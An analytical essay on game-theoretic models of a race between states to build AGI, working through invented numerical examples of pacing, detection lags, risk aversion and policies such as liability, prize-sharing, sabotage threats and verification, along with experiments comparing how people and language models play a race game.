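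A stronger rivalry (a higher β) makes joint pacing possible at lower hazards. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because two states that advance together now gain very little. The upper cutoff does not depend on β and stays at 1, so racing and pacing are both equilibria over a wider range of hazards. In Tan's game, adding a loss from defeat made the race worse because the follower could not respond. Here, a state that starts a race soon has a rival racing against it, so a greater loss from the rival's racing reduces the gain from starting.

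### Strategies that remember the past

The equilibria above are Markov perfect. In other subgame-perfect equilibria, a state can punish its rival forever for one sprint. Fudenberg and Koh show that such punishment does not make permanent pacing possible at lower hazards. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent joint pacing is an equilibrium outcome exactly when the pacing value is at least the racing value, the same lower cutoff as before. Both states pace until one deviates, then both race forever. The threat is credible because universal racing is an equilibrium in this range. No punishment can be harsher, because a state can always secure at least its payoff from a mutual race. The result also covers other earnings functions, provided that a state's own progress always raises its earnings by a minimum proportion and its rival's progress never does.

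However, states that remember past moves can sustain outcomes that are more rewarding than pacing but also more dangerous. Two states can have higher total earnings when one is well ahead than when they are level. With α = 2 and β = 1, their combined earnings rise from 2 to 7.8 if one state advances a unit alone, but only to 5.4 if both advance. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard is constant and r + h is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the states take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. This construction does not apply to the main example, where r alone exceeds α.

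At low hazards, perpetual joint racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome from a tie on the threshold if r plus the effective hazard also exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the main example that bound is 5, but r plus any hazard below the lower cutoff is less than 3.5. The theorem therefore does not settle whether patient states could do something other than race.

When the hazard is high, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. A state can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. If each state knows it can fall back on that minimum later, it can secure a slightly higher one now, and repeating the argument raises the minimum towards a limit. An equilibrium with too much risk would give a payoff below this limit, so it cannot exist.

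The bound requires r to exceed α and g to exceed one half, so it does not apply to the main example, where g is exactly one half. It is also weak at moderate hazards. With g = 0.9, a constant hazard and the other values unchanged, the guarantee first exceeds the racing value at a hazard of about 14, although the racing strategy stops being an equilibrium at 0.2. Below about 14, the bound allows as much risk as a full-speed race.

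### Models that rivals cannot see

A company can train a powerful model and use it internally before anyone outside knows. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by a fixed lag, written here as τ, between developing a capability and deploying it. A model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. Each state begins by pacing and continues until it sees a departure from pacing, then races from then on.

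A state that cheats can race unseen for τ units of time. Its rival then responds, but the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − g)τ for as long as both survive. Take a constant hazard of 0.9 with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. While the rival is still pacing, the cheat's earnings grow at α − gβ = 1.5. After subtracting the discount rate and the hazard, their expected present value shrinks at 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. Once both race, earnings grow at 1 and their expected present value shrinks at 2.9. The total is

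value of cheating = (1 − exp(−2.4τ))/2.4 + exp(−2.4τ)/2.9

Pacing lasts only if this is no more than its own value of 0.40. At the longest tolerable lag, the two are equal:

exp(−2.4τ) = (1/2.4 − 0.40)/(1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.232

τ = −ln(0.232)/2.4 = 0.61

At zero lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as a mutual race. At a lag of one unit, it is worth 0.41, so pacing breaks down. The table below shows the same calculation at other hazards.

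| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | As a share of the average time to disaster in a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 1.50 | 148% |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a state would not gain by racing even if its rival never responded, so pacing does not depend on detection. Just above the lower cutoff, pacing requires almost immediate detection. Both states racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and hazard, because neither state can reduce the danger alone when the two are tied.

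A lag also increases what a state can lose by trying restraint. With τ at 0.61, a state that paces while its rival secretly races falls 0.30 units behind. In the race that follows, it earns about 46% less than if it had kept level, and its rival earns about 36% more. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress.

In this model, the tolerable lag is constant because the maximum speed never changes. In Gan's model of rival countries, cheating gets easier the longer a pause lasts, because both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. Voluntary cooperation lasts for about 19 months, because it requires at least 6.9 months in which to respond to cheating. Mutual racing is an equilibrium throughout.

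### How long a unit of time is

One unit of time is how long a state at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. It has no fixed length in years in the model, but the discount rate gives one way to convert it. The example's discount rate is 3 per unit, so if a government discounts at 5% a year, one unit is 60 years. The hazard of 0.9 per unit is then 1.5% a year, and the tolerable lag is about 37 years.

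If the hazard is instead 30% a year, one unit of model time is three years and the tolerable lag is just under two years, but the discount rate becomes 100% a year. The main example therefore cannot represent a fast race between patient governments.

Another example, also with invented values, measures time in years and sets r at 10% a year, α at 0.5, β at 0.45, g at 0.5 and the hazard at 10% a year. A state that races while its rival stands still increases its earnings by 50% a year, but it gains little if both race. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 2.5% and 25% a year, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing is worth 13.3 years of current earnings and racing is worth 6.7. Pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to 3.8 years, and tied states above the safety threshold would pause for up to eight years to let safety catch up.

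### Assumptions behind the cutoffs

As in Tan's model, safety research advances at the same rate even if the states pause capability. In practice, researchers may need stronger models to learn how to control them. The productivity of safety research is also uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a regulator who promises both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline on delay needs to know the least that safety research could achieve. States that agree to pace themselves would need similar knowledge to determine what speed is safe.

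The model also assumes that a completely safe speed exists. If some danger remained at any speed, it would reduce the value of both racing and pacing, as a higher discount rate would. If racing added a constant hazard on top of that danger, the two cutoffs would not change, but pacing would no longer prevent disaster in the long run.

Development has no direct cost, so the only reason to slow down is the hazard. If racing required more chips and staff than pacing, restraint would be easier to sustain.

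In a disaster, each firm loses only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also considered losses to society. This matters more for states, which would lose lives as well as income. Suppose that in a disaster a state loses its future earnings and suffers a further loss equal to them, measured by the value of pacing from that point. In the main example, mutual pacing then becomes better than mutual racing at a hazard of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

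The assumption that most favours restraint is that no lead is decisive. However far one state gets ahead, its rival can keep developing and can therefore always respond to a sprint by racing too. If a large enough lead let a state shut down its rival's programme, a state close to that lead would no longer fear retaliation, and its incentives would resemble those in Tan's model.

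## When the states differ, misjudge each other or dislike risk

Tan's basic race is between two identical, risk-neutral states that each know the other's position exactly. Real governments differ in how careful they are, how much they stand to lose and how close they are to AGI, and they often misjudge each other. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows which ones are necessary for the ruin cost to cancel. Unless stated otherwise, the winner takes everything and the first deployment ends the game. The numbers are again invented.

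### Believing that the rival is less careful

Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be aligned with probability q and its rival's with a lower probability, qᵣ. Its payoffs are then

L = qV − (1 − q)D − I

F = −(1 − qᵣ)D

L − F = qV − I + D(q − qᵣ)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected loss that the state believes it prevents by deploying in its rival's place. Setting L − F to zero gives a new preemption threshold:

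V = (I − D(q − qᵣ))/q

In the snapshot, q = 0.5, D = 100 and I = 1. If the state puts its rival's chance of alignment at 0.45, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls from 2 to −8. A negative threshold means the state would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival go first.

The ruin cost D no longer cancels, and a larger D now speeds up the race. The threshold is 1 when D is 10, zero when D is 20, and negative when D is larger. In general, it is negative when q − qᵣ exceeds I/D. With the earlier estimates of $100 million for deployment and $3,400 trillion for extinction, a difference of one part in 34 million is enough, so the threshold would be negative for almost any government that thinks it is more careful than its rival.

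Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies, citing Elon Musk, who founded xAI to counter competitors he considered misaligned. Tan also predicts that if each state thinks it is safer than the other, a warning shot would speed up the race by raising their estimates of D.

All of this still assumes that the rival will deploy if this state does not. A state that expects nobody to deploy still has a break-even threshold of 102. By the earlier test of waiting against following, a state facing the snapshot's prize of 30 should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to deploy, compared with 72% without the premium. If AGI is worthless, the figure is 93%.

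Two states cannot both be the safer one. If they agree about which of them is, the premium becomes a penalty for the other state, which would be replacing a safer deployment with its own. That state prefers to follow until the prize reaches

V = (I + D(q − qᵣ))/qᵣ

where qᵣ is now its own chance of alignment. This is 13.3 in the example. The safer state has no reason to deploy at a prize of 2 if its rival will not move before 13.3, so it can wait until the prize is almost that high.

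We can apply this to the dated example by giving one state a safety-learning rate of 0.1 and the other 0.09. The table shows the date of the first deployment and the alignment probability at that date, calculated using the higher rate.

| What the states believe | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They are equally safe | 0.95 years, q = 9% | 0.95 years, q = 9% |
| Each thinks itself the safer one | 0.5 years, q = 5% | 5 weeks, q = 1% |
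| Both agree which is safer | 3.1 years, q = 27% | 15.7 years, q = 79% |

Tan's result that the ruin cost D has no effect therefore holds only when the states consider themselves equally safe. A higher D deters racing if both states agree that one is slightly safer, but it speeds up the race if each believes that it is the slightly safer one. The second case seems more likely between governments that distrust each other, since the first requires one of them to admit that its AGI is the more dangerous.

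### When a disaster would hurt one state more

Tan leaves unequal ruin costs to future research, but it follows from the basic equations that they do not change the preemption threshold. If one state would lose D₁ in a disaster and the other D₂, the first state has (1 − q)D₁ in both L and F, and the second has (1 − q)D₂ in both. Each cost cancels when the state compares L with F, so both thresholds are still I/q. The cancellation requires only that each state's own loss be the same whichever state deployed.

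That condition could fail if, say, a misaligned AGI mostly damaged the networks of the country that deployed it. Suppose a state would lose 100 from its own failed deployment and 80 from its rival's. Its threshold in the snapshot rises to (1 + 0.5 × 20)/0.5 = 22, and each further unit of difference between the two losses raises it by one.

Unequal harm has a larger effect on whether a race starts. A state with a ruin cost of 10 breaks even at a prize of 12, so at the snapshot's prize of 30 it would gain 9 by deploying even without a rival. A state with a ruin cost of 100 would never deploy without a rival, but it knows that the other state will deploy, and it would rather lose 36 by leading than 50 by following.

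The same thing happens in the earlier example in which q can never exceed 0.9 and V can never exceed 200. Mutual waiting was an equilibrium there if D was above 1,790. When the two states' ruin costs differ, the lower one determines whether both can wait. If one state's ruin cost is 5,000 and the other's is 1,000, the second would eventually gain 79 by deploying, and backward induction then brings the first deployment all the way forward.

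### What a secure lead allows

If one state can deploy an AGI today and its rival will not have one until some later date, the rival cannot preempt it before then. In the snapshot, the advanced state can therefore ignore the preemption threshold of 2 and wait for a prize above its break-even threshold of 102. Tan calls this a period of effective monopoly and argues that it requires reliable monitoring, because a state that cannot confirm its lead has to act as if it had none.

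The lead helps the advanced state only until its rival can also deploy. From then on, each state would rather deploy first than second, so the advanced state deploys just before its rival is ready. In the dated example, if the rival needs five years, the probability of alignment is 39% and the advanced state's expected loss is 55. If the rival needs ten years, the probability is 63% and the expected loss is 21. The expected loss is 91 if the two states are level. With a lead of more than 13.2 years, the advanced state can expect to gain.

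In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, a larger lead makes restraint less attractive because the leader earns more from being ahead and gives up some of that by slowing down. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state earns nothing from an AGI it has built but not deployed, so it loses little by holding it back.

Tan also expects monitoring to create a danger: a lagging state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system, which Tan calls a breakout. Tan's payoffs alone don't give the lagging state a reason to do this. Suppose the advanced state's AGI has an alignment probability of 0.5 and the lagging state's rushed one has 0.2. With a prize of 30, the lagging state does worse by 25 if it deploys first than if it follows, because its own AGI is much more likely to ruin everyone. It breaks out only if it also fears defeat. Adding the subjugation loss B raises the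 value of going first by 0.5B, so B has to exceed 50, half the ruin cost.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse this decision more fully in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They find that a lagging state deploys a risky technology before catching up with the leader only if the two are intensely hostile and the laggard is capable. These conditions match the two terms in the calculation above, since hostility raises B and capability narrows the gap in safety or raises the prize.

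*The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership brings high rewards, whether the two can avoid a race depends on how far apart they are.

### Races in which progress is secret

A state that has to guess its rival's progress can make a serious mistake. If the rival will be ready in year 10 but the advanced state believes it will be ready in year 5, the advanced state deploys five years too soon, with an alignment probability of 39% instead of 63%.

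Secrecy can also slow a race down. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied a two-player game in *Preemption Games with Private Information*. Each player's progress jumps upward at random moments, and only that player sees the jumps, as when rival firms keep discoveries secret before filing a patent. Each player pays a running cost to stay in the game. Either can end it at any time and collect a payoff that rises with their own progress, and moving first is an advantage.

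In the equilibrium, each player stops once their progress passes a threshold that falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably achieved little, so waiting carries little risk. Later, the rival has had more chances to advance and may be one discovery away from stopping, so each player is willing to stop with less progress.

If the players can see each other's progress, the race unravels at once. Each stops at a low level for fear that the other will stop first, which makes the other willing to stop at a lower level still. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove, under some conditions on the payoffs, that the race is shorter on average when progress is public than when it is private. Even when progress is private, players late in the game stop sooner than a planner maximising their joint payoff would. If the second player's payoff doesn't depend on how far the first had got, they do so throughout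 the game.

In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) model two potential competitors who enter at random, secret times. Each learns of the other only when the other moves and ends the game. Here too, private information tends to reduce the losses from rushing.

Neither model was designed for a race in which one player can ruin both. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that a rival's progress never benefits the player who comes second, but progress in safety research does, because it makes the rival less likely to ruin both.

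The dated example shows what a shared disaster adds. Let a state believe that its rival will deploy at some unknown moment, with a constant hazard of doing so. Leaving out discounting, the state gains by waiting a little longer if

yearly rise in L > hazard of preemption × (L − F)

In year 5, L is rising by 7.7 a year and L − F is 5.5. The state should keep waiting unless the hazard exceeds 1.4 a year, meaning that it expects the rival to deploy within about nine months on average. By year 10, an expected wait of less than two and a half years is enough to make it deploy. If D is 1,000 instead of 100, the state in year 5 should hold on unless it expects the rival within about a month. The ruin cost matters again, as it did when the states took turns, because the state cannot plan to deploy an instant before its rival. (The calculation takes the hazard as given, although in equilibrium it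 would depend on the rival's own reasoning.)

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states trade the safety of a dangerous military technology against performance in the race, and each state's capability is unknown to everyone, known only to that state, or public. Revealing capabilities lowers risk when states turn out to be far apart, because they compete less, but raises it when they turn out to be close, because they cut safety to win. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

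In a winner-takes-all AGI race, which is about as decisive as a race can be, these results and those on patent races give reason to doubt that openness about capabilities would make the race safer. But they concern states that are going to compete. States that have agreed to hold back each need to know that the other is doing so, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model pacing collapses if a sprint takes long enough to detect. The effect of secrecy therefore depends on whether the states would otherwise hold back.

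### How aversion to risk changes the choice

A risk-averse state has a concave utility function, so each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. In this example, each state has total wealth of 110, and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. In the snapshot, a follower ends up with 110 if the AGI is aligned and 10 if it is not. A leader ends up with 109 + V if the AGI is aligned and 9 if it is not.

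With q at one half, leading and following have the same expected utility when the products of the two outcomes are equal:

(109 + V) × 9 = 110 × 10

V = 13.2

For the break-even threshold, the comparison is with keeping 110 for certain, so the right-hand side becomes 110 × 110 and V is about 1,235.

| In the snapshot | Risk-neutral state | Risk-averse state |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 2 | 13 |
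| Break-even threshold | 102 | 1,235 |
| Chance of the rival deploying above which a state deploys at V = 30 | 72% | 95% |

Risk aversion makes deployment much less attractive to a state that thinks its rival might wait. It has little effect on a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy, because following also carries an even chance of ruin. Leading is still better than following at a prize of 30. Risk aversion shifts the suicide region from 2–102 to 13–1,235.

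Even the rise in the preemption threshold depends on the leader still bearing the deployment cost of 1 after a disaster, which leaves it with 9 and the follower with 10. Under log utility, that one-unit difference matters a great deal to a state so poor. If the cost went uncollected after a disaster, both states would have 10, and the leader would be better off than the follower whenever V exceeded 1. That would hold for every D and every utility function that rises with wealth, however risk-averse the state.

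### More than two states

For identical states, the algebra supports Tan's claim that the cancellation carries over to a race among many players. If there are n states and each follower gets a share S of the prize, then

L − F = (1 − nS)qV − I

With S = 0, the threshold is I/q for any number of states. If followers receive something, having more of them leaves less for the leader and raises the threshold. With S = 0.1, the threshold in the snapshot is 2.5 for two states and 4 for five.

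The planner's threshold grows much faster, because every state suffers the disaster:

V = (I + n(1 − q)D)/q

This is 202 for two states, 502 for five and about 19,000 for 190, roughly the number of countries. The preemption threshold is still 2 if the winner takes everything, so the gap between the race and what a planner would choose widens as more countries share the danger, including those with no AGI programme.

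Tan's claim covers only the comparison between leading and following. Where restraint depends on every state judging that deployment isn't worth the risk, the number of states matters, because one mistaken state is enough to end it. Tan cites Bostrom and colleagues, who call this the unilateralist's curse. If each state independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should deploy, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two states, 41% with five and 65% with ten. When states differ in safety, the saviour premium also applies to whichever rival seems likely to move next, and a larger group is more likely to include one that looks reckless.

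For companies, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues separate the effect of the number of competitors from the effect of the resources each one has. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the market exceeds the critical size above which firms race at an expected loss.

### How people and language models play a race

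These results assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and asked each to choose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

Safe development moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. In each round, Unsafe earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and Safe earned 1, while against an Unsafe rival they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front won 100, or the two split it if they were level. A winner or tied winner could then lose everything they had earned in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a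 maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The main analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their risk preference, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the rival's last move mattered most. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the participant's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

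The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The choices also depend on everything earlier in the race, so these associations don't measure the effect of a single move.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player game and compared 420 of their trajectories with 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves did not resemble the human mix. Eleven common patterns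 covered 87% of all the trajectories. People produced all eleven, while GPT-5-nano and the two Claude models kept almost entirely to two or three, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's trajectories fitted none.

The models did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players increased. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

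It is also unclear how well language models follow such a game. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The models given a range of risk attitudes in their prompts played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often with the boldest attitude than with the most cautious. A simulation that used these models to represent governments would mostly reflect the risk attitude its designer wrote into the prompt.

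The main difficulty in applying this game to states is who bears the risk. In the game, a setback hits only a company that wins or ties, so a company that comes second avoids it. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the rival always chooses Unsafe and the race lasts nine rounds, the average. We calculate that matching the rival every time is worth 6.8. Choosing Safe once, and so losing the race, is worth 16.6, because the loser keeps all its earlier earnings. In Tan's race, a state that comes second is not protected from a setback in this way.

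The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether shared ruin deters anyone. But participants responded more to the other player's last move than to the size of the risk, which supports the weight that the waiting test gives to beliefs about the rival. Testing the cancellation itself would require a version in which one player's setback wipes out both players' earnings and the size of that loss varies between groups.

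## Testing policies in the model

A policy can alter the race by changing the payoffs L and F or what each state expects its rival to do. A change in payoffs can be tested by writing the policy into the equation it affects, setting L equal to F again, and seeing how far the preemption threshold rises. Tan proposes changing the payoffs through liability and prize-sharing, and doubts that voluntary pauses would work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A policy that alters expectations changes p, the probability that the rival deploys, but not the threshold. The states in the snapshot prefer to wait whenever p is below 72%.

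The tests below use the snapshot's invented numbers, with a preemption threshold of 2, a planner's threshold of 202 and a current prize of 30. Raising the preemption threshold above 30 removes the incentive to go first today, and raising it to 202 matches the planner's threshold. Each policy also needs someone to enforce it, and no court or regulator has power over the United States or China.

### Making the leader pay

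Suppose a regulator charges the leader an extra amount C if its AGI is misaligned. The follower's payoff stays the same and the leader's becomes

L = qV − (1 − q)(D + C) − I

Setting L equal to F cancels D, as before, but not C:

V = (I + (1 − q)C)/q

The planner's threshold is (I + 2(1 − q)D)/q, so the preemption threshold equals it when C = 2D. Tan calls this the double liability rule. In the snapshot, a liability of 200 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 202.

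The liability also makes leading less profitable, so the break-even threshold rises from 102 to 302. The suicide region now runs from 202 to 302, the same width as before, although Tan says the liability eliminates it. At a prize of 202, the leader and the follower each expect to lose 50, and the regulator expects to collect 100.

Paying the money to the follower would work better. Each unit then lowers L and raises F, so a payment of D, or 100, is enough. The follower gets back what it loses in a disaster, the leader bears both states' losses, and all three thresholds equal 202. Ordinary damages work this way, but they require a disaster that leaves one state able to pay and the other able to collect.

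Nobody could collect after an extinction, so Tan wants the leader to hand over the money before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account with an independent custodian. A state that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money whether or not disaster followed. This does not match the equation above, which multiplies C by the chance of disaster. If forfeiture is certain, the equations are

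L = qV − (1 − q)D − C − I

V = (I + C)/q

The collateral that matches the planner's threshold is then 2(1 − q)D, which is 100 in the snapshot. Collateral of 2D would push the threshold to 402.

Tan's December 2025 draft aimed only to raise the preemption threshold to the original break-even threshold, and it gave a different formula for the necessary liability, S(I + (1 − q)D)/(1 − S). This is zero when S = 0, which would mean that a winner-takes-all race needs no liability. But solving the draft's condition with S = 0 gives a liability of D, or 100.

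Since a state with a certificate gets its money back, the collateral works as a fine for skipping the safety test. In the dated example, suppose the certifier requires an alignment probability of 90%, which takes 23 years of research. Until then, the advantage of leading is never more than 89, so collateral of 89 keeps both states from deploying for 23 years instead of 0.95 years. The amount does not depend on the size of the disaster, because the fine only has to outweigh the leader's advantage. However, the certifier must be able to measure q, and the evidence on q so far is mostly opinion.

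Tan accepts that no state could post 2D, but argues that a smaller sum would still help. With the earlier estimates for the United States, 2D is $6,800 trillion. When q is one half, it would take about $30 trillion, roughly a year of US output, to outweigh the leader's advantage. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022. The freeze showed that custodians can withhold a large state's money, but Russia continued its war, and the sum was only about a hundredth of the $30 trillion needed here.

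A state might also decide that dominance is worth losing the collateral, as Tan points out. At the snapshot's prize of 30, forfeiting 14 is enough to cancel the advantage of leading. If the state also fears a subjugation loss of 30, the forfeit has to be 29.

Tan adds that collateral would deter even a deployment that risked extinction, because the leader faces "Knightian" uncertainty and cannot assign probabilities to survivable and existential disasters. That assumption fits poorly with a model in which each state knows q and D and averages over the outcomes. The argument is also unnecessary if a state forfeits its collateral solely for deploying without a certificate, since it then loses the collateral whichever kind of disaster it risked.

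### Sharing the prize

A share S for the follower raises the preemption threshold to I/((1 − 2S)q). Setting this equal to the planner's threshold gives

1 − 2S = I/(I + 2(1 − q)D)

S* = (1 − q)D/(I + 2(1 − q)D)

In the snapshot, S* is 50/101, or 0.495. Sharing also lowers what the leader keeps, so the leader's break-even threshold rises to 202 as well. This policy therefore does close the suicide region.

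Smaller shares have little effect. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the preemption threshold only from 2 to 4, and giving it 40% raises it to 10. The leader's extra share only has to be worth more than the cost of deployment, which is small. If the prize were 600,000 times that cost, as in the earlier estimate, leading would still be better than following even if the follower received 49.999% of the prize.

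When the follower's share is exactly one half, the race becomes a war of attrition, because each state would rather the other deployed. With a prize of 300, leading is worth 24 and following 25. If each state deploys at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between deploying and waiting, and both discount at 5% a year, one of them deploys after about five months on average. With V and q unchanged, a follower's share of 60% raises the average wait to 34 years. Tan recommends setting the share above S* as a precaution, because delay forfeits only a finite gain while ruin is permanent. But S* is within half a percentage point of one half, so even a modest margin could produce a very long standoff.

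Tan proposes using the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. Under this clause, AI developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The money goes to those causes rather than to the rival. If both states value the causes equally, the donation adds the same amount to L and F and cancels out, just as the ruin cost does. The leader's advantage then falls only by the amount the leader gives away, so reaching a threshold of 202 means donating 99% of the prize.

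Bova and colleagues get more encouraging results by adding a windfall clause to the race of Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms choose how much safety to give up for speed. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. It narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it reduces each firm's enmity towards a rival's victory. Suppose two firms can see each other's capabilities, have enmity and maximum capability both at 1, and consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, pledging half the prize reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 49% and raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.28. Pledging the whole prize removes the risk and raises the payoff to 0.6. A partial pledge helps here because a firm adjusts its safety gradually as the stakes shrink, whereas a state in Tan's race goes first as long as leading is even slightly better.

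Bova and colleagues also find that firms gain from a clause in more cases when the competition is more dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The finding about withdrawal applies only before anyone has won. They acknowledge that the winner might afterwards be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

Even slight doubts about payment can undo the bargain between states. If the leader has promised the follower 49.5% of the prize and both states put the chance of payment at 99%, the preemption threshold falls from 202 to 101. At 90% it falls to 18, which is below the current prize. Yet the race is winner-takes-all because an aligned AGI is supposed to let the leader dominate its rival completely, and the leader could then break the promise without penalty. A leader too weak to break the promise would probably have to share much of the prize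 anyway.

Money also cannot make up for everything the follower loses. Bova and colleagues assume the prize is divisible, but a state cannot easily hand over half its military supremacy. If the follower receives 49.5% of a prize of 30 and still suffers a subjugation loss of 30, the advantage of leading is 14, the same as with no sharing and no subjugation.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Critics reply that a state might not notice its rival's breakthrough in time, and that an attack could start a war.

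Suppose sabotage stops a deployment with probability s, and that a successful attack costs the leader only what it spent on deploying. Then

L = (1 − s)(qV − (1 − q)D) − I

F = −(1 − s)(1 − q)D

V = I/((1 − s)q)

The ruin cost cancels out again. Sabotage that works half the time raises the threshold from 2 to 4, and sabotage must work 99% of the time to raise it to 202. The leader has little to lose by trying to deploy, and if it can rebuild after sabotage, it can try again. If sabotage works 90% of the time, the leader needs ten attempts on average to succeed, although the delays give safety research more time.

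Deterrence is stronger if the attack destroys something valuable. At the current prize of 30, sabotage with a 50% chance of success would remove the leader's advantage if it also destroyed data centres worth 13 to the leader.

A threat of sabotage works only if the state making it would carry it out. The follower expects to lose 50 if it lets the deployment go ahead. An attack with an even chance of success saves it 25 on average, so it should attack if it expects to lose less than that in the resulting conflict. A higher ruin cost makes the follower willing to accept a more damaging conflict, which makes its threat more believable and can therefore deter deployment.

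The table compares how strong each policy would have to be in the snapshot.

| Policy | To remove the incentive to lead at a prize of 30 | To reach the planner's threshold of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine after a disaster | 28 | 200 |
| Compensation to the follower after a disaster | 14 | 100 |
| Collateral forfeited for certain | 14 | 100 |
| Follower's share of the prize | 47% | 49.5% |
| Donation to causes both states value equally | 93% | 99% |
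| Success rate of sabotage, with no further cost | 93% | 99% |

### Verifying what the rival is doing

Verification changes what the states know, so it works through p. Tan has in mind monitoring of computing hardware, compulsory outside audits and requirements that developers be able to interpret their systems. As described earlier, these measures would bring calm while the rival is far from an AGI and possibly a breakout near the end.

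The waiting test can reproduce both effects. Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival is about to deploy at 80%, which is above the critical 72%, so it plans to go first. Inspectors then visit the rival. They notice real preparations four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the state should lower its estimate to 44% and wait. If they find preparations, the estimate rises to 100% and the state deploys at once.

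A clean inspection might not reassure a very suspicious state. An initial estimate of 95% falls only to 79%, and the state still deploys. But if the ruin cost were 200 instead of 100, the critical probability would be 86%, and the state would wait after the same inspection. Verification allows the size of the disaster to affect each state's decision, because it leaves the state less than certain that its rival will deploy.

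Tan would pair verification with prize-sharing to prevent the final sprint. In the earlier example of a breakout, a lagging state with a much less safe AGI deployed first only if its subjugation loss exceeded 50. If each side had promised the other a quarter of the prize, that threshold would have been about 60, a small improvement. A promise that also protected the loser's independence would do more. Tan notes that collateral also requires verification, because the custodian has to know whether a deployment was certified.

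States can refuse inspections or end them. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The expulsion gave other governments almost four years' warning. Fudenberg and Koh's results on detection lags suggest that the length of the equivalent warning for AI could decide whether restraint lasts.

### Warning shots when waiting is possible

Tan's argument that a warning shot would not slow the race relies mainly on D cancelling out. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and invest less in preventing it.

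The argument about D assumes that someone will deploy. In the earlier case, the alignment probability never exceeds 0.9 and the prize never exceeds 200, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium if D is above 1,790. Suppose both governments put D at 1,500. A state deploying alone could eventually expect to gain 29, and fear of that later deployment starts a race now. A warning shot then raises both estimates to 2,500. Deploying alone would now bring an expected loss of at least 71, so neither state has a reason to deploy if the other holds back.

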